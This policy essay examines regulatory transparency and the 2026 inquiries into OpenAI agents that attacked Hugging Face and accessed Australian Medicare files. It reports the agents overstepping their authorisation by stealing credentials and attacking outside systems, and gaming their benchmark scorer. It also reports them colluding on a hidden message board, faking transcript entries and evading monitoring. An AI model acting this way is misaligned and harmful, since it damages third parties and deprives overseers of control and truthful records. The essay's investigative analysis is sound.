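There is a good case for secrecy during an investigation. Publication can harm innocent companies and reveal security details. It may also spread an official's misreading of a technical document before the company can point out the mistake. Companies may be less frank in informal talks, from which the AI Office evidently learns a good deal, if they expect their answers to be published.

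Most of these reasons weaken once the investigators have finished. The public has an interest in knowing whether the developer of a widely used model ran the tests it was supposed to run, and companies that build on the model have an even stronger interest. Publication could save other regulators from asking the same questions. It would also expose the investigators' errors, since a former employee could point out a wrong date. Italy's data protection authority published its decision against OpenAI in full, so anyone can still read when the company drafted its impact assessment, even though a court has annulled the fine.

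The FTC has shown that a regulator can publish facts it obtained by compulsion without ruling on them. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report describing the kinds of rights the cloud companies had acquired over the AI developers, without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The subject was commercially sensitive, and the companies still do business with each other.

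The Commission could publish a similar summary when it finishes with a set of information requests, whether or not it opens proceedings. In a page or two, it could state which duties it had asked about, whether the company had answered, and the dates and versions of any tests, but not their contents. Article 9 already gives the company a week to object, and the same period could apply here. Inconclusive evidence would be harder to handle, because a statement that the Commission couldn't establish whether a test took place would damage a company that had run the test but kept poor records. The company would have weaker grounds for complaint than most, though, because the Act requires providers to document their evaluations.

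## What investigations of the 2026 AI agent intrusions established

The most detailed public account of frontier models misbehaving inside a developer's own systems came from an investigation that no authority had ordered. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the records of the AI agents responsible (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own). OpenAI and the researchers published separate reports on 26 August.

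### How the investigation began

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company was reporting a crime by an unknown attacker and did not accuse any AI developer of breaking a rule.

OpenAI's inquiry grew out of its own monitoring. Its technical report describes an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

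The attacker's identity is one of the best-supported findings in the case because two companies with separate records and different interests reached the same answer. Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but had not known whose model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

No outside complaint seems to have started the investigation, although outsiders shaped it. On 28 July, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Six of the seven questions they agreed on closely resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

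### The two reports of 26 August

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published one joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what the investigators saw and what OpenAI kept outside their remit.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who arranged it | OpenAI, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood, by agreement with OpenAI and without payment |
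| Main evidence | OpenAI's own systems, alerts and response records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Time | About five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | The researchers, but OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| Period covered | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, as set by OpenAI |

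Neither report is a check on the other. The three researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often arrange expert help this way, partly because it may let them keep the experts' work confidential in a lawsuit. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's description of what CrowdStrike validated, which is weaker evidence than a signed CrowdStrike report would be.

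### What the second and third visits changed

The researchers' original agreement gave them two days. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before acting), then about 200 more. It handed over the complete contents of the agents' message board only late on the last day. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the researchers couldn't tell how much they were missing.

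On their second visit, the researchers measured how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 to the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the researchers had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

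OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, and they concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair best estimate, but with one miss in a sample of 100, the share from other agents could be as high as about 4.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Many transcripts were also incomplete, so the researchers estimated that they could read a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

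The third visit also revealed that some of the evidence was false. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this trick, and no case in which an agent had rewritten its earlier record. They acknowledge, however, that successful tampering might leave no trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so they might have been able to alter it before it was copied.

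If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would have worked from less than half of the evidence and would probably have taken all of it at face value. They deserve credit for asking for more, and OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing when it could have refused.

### Counts and dates

The strongest figures in the joint report come directly from the message board. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

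The figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that read the transcripts and flagged every agent that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) overstates the count when it says that about 700 agents "directly attacked" the company. The figure is still far higher than the earlier assumption the newspaper compared it with, which was one or two agents.

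The timeline is reliable to the day but less reliable to the minute. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock. They checked the method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. The estimates are precise enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but they may not show which of two agents made a discovery first if their discoveries were only minutes apart.

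The two reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues report two, and OpenAI reports 14. The counts may cover different things, but neither report explains the difference. At the end of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers think that something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what.

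### Causes

OpenAI also asked whether the test had contributed, and it fairly clearly had. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its creators hadn't intended any task to be impossible, but an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, came across the shared software store that OpenAI had provided, and found each other there.

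The transcripts support each step of that explanation, but they don't prove that solvable tasks would have prevented the attack. Testing that would require rerunning the same model on a corrected set of tasks. The researchers couldn't do this because they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own staff, but says it moved the model's files to restricted storage, so the experiment may still be possible.

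The claim about impossible tasks comes from outsiders who read the transcripts, so it deserves more trust than the claim, made by OpenAI alone, that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought that certain filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They didn't check this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

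### What the traces say about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, in order to fool it. A month earlier, the usual explanation had been that the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test.

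Their evidence for this comes from AI analysts they used to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons given in each chain of thought. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
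| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The July explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The researchers write that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. An agent's chain of thought may also leave out what drove its behaviour.

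A bigger weakness is that the analysts reading the material were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a bland description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan.

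The reassuring findings are less certain than the incriminating ones. In their searches, the researchers found very little reasoning about hiding things from humans, but they say they can't rule out stronger examples. An incriminating quotation can be checked by anyone with the transcript. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This establishes that the text appeared in the agent's reasoning before it acted, but a court would have to decide whether software can "know" that it lacks permission in the sense that a law on computer intrusion requires.

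### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The most useful facts for a complainant are in OpenAI's own report, which gives dates for several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
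- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store. They took it offline.
- On 7 July, cyber tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more gently, saying that the significance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

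These dates are probably right, because companies rarely invent evidence against themselves. The list may be incomplete, though, because OpenAI chose what to include and the outside researchers had agreed not to examine its response. An investigator could fill any gaps by asking for every alert between May and July and the name of whoever closed it. Whether a careful company would have stopped the tests on 27 June is a question of both fact and judgment. By then, staff had seen agents probing the research network but had not yet seen them attack another company.

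### Who could change the text

OpenAI had no formal power to rewrite the researchers' conclusions, but it could redact any information that wasn't public. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report to the company. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The researchers could describe the terms of the agreement and say whether anything important was missing. They write that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

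OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A redaction statement cannot solve this problem, because it does not cover sentences that an author decided not to write.

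The researchers sent OpenAI versions of their report on 1, 2, 7, 13, 19 and 21 August. A regulator could find out how much this mattered by obtaining all six and comparing them with the published text, to see which changes followed from new data and which from the company's comments.

Corrections are easier to follow when they are dated. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI updated its account to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. Another edit to the public record replaced strong language about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections. Dubach argues that such changes are not failures of reporting as long as they are made openly. That seems right, and it applies to regulators' findings as well.

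### The Medicare files in Australia

In a second case, in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The main issue is how much time passed before OpenAI told the government, which a hearing in October considered along with the incident itself.

An inquiry can establish a delay like this from three dates, without any theory of how the model works. Server logs should show when the access occurred, the company's internal messages should show when someone at OpenAI discovered it, and the government's own files should show when it was notified. The discovery date is the most open to argument, because an automated alert may come weeks before an employee understands it, as happened with the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

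Whether the delay broke the law is a separate question. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to report breaches of personal information they hold if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. An agency whose files somebody else has read may therefore have to report a breach even if the intruder does not. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. It also covers only data behind some form of access control, which may exclude a file that is non-public only because nobody has published the link to it.

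An investigation could accurately establish how many days OpenAI took to tell the government without settling whether OpenAI had to tell it at all. Learning that no such duty existed would be useful in itself, since a legislature can create a reporting duty much more easily than it can establish a missing date.

### Voluntary access and compulsory inquiry

The voluntary investigation was fast. The researchers were working inside OpenAI nine days after it linked its agents to the attack, and they published less than four weeks after that. California issued subpoenas about a month later and, by its own account, obtained little from them. The researchers had read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which the European Commission probably couldn't have compelled.

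OpenAI also gave the researchers free access to its models for the reading. They used about $400,000 worth in six days, and OpenAI raised their usage limits tenfold so that they could work faster. A regulator would need a budget for this and would have to decide whose model to use. The developer's own model may be biased towards the agents under investigation, and using a competitor's would expose confidential records to a rival. A good enough open-weight model running on the regulator's computers would avoid both problems.

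Because access was voluntary, OpenAI set the dates and could veto the questions. The researchers could study what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, but not the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company had responded properly. Findings on those subjects could have harmed OpenAI the most, and a compulsory inquiry could have started with them.

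It might also have stalled over the unsettled question of whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. METR did not need a statute to investigate because it had been invited. Companies under investigation by a prosecutor also tend to speak through their lawyers, so the nine researchers who spoke frankly might not have done so.

The reports reached people in power. METR's president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the reports influenced California's lawsuit or the Commission's questions to OpenAI that autumn. No authority had to respond to either report or say what it made of the findings.

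Voluntary access has widened since August, when safeguards were off limits. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for weaknesses and had found several new ones. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR had also called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

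The two methods would work best in sequence. Outside researchers could investigate first, while memories are fresh and the company is still cooperative, and publish the questions they weren't allowed to ask. An authority could then use its powers to pursue those questions. In the meantime, the developer would have to keep the evidence, including every draft of the outside report. OpenAI says it has kept the model, but a duty to do so would be safer than relying on the next company to make the same choice.
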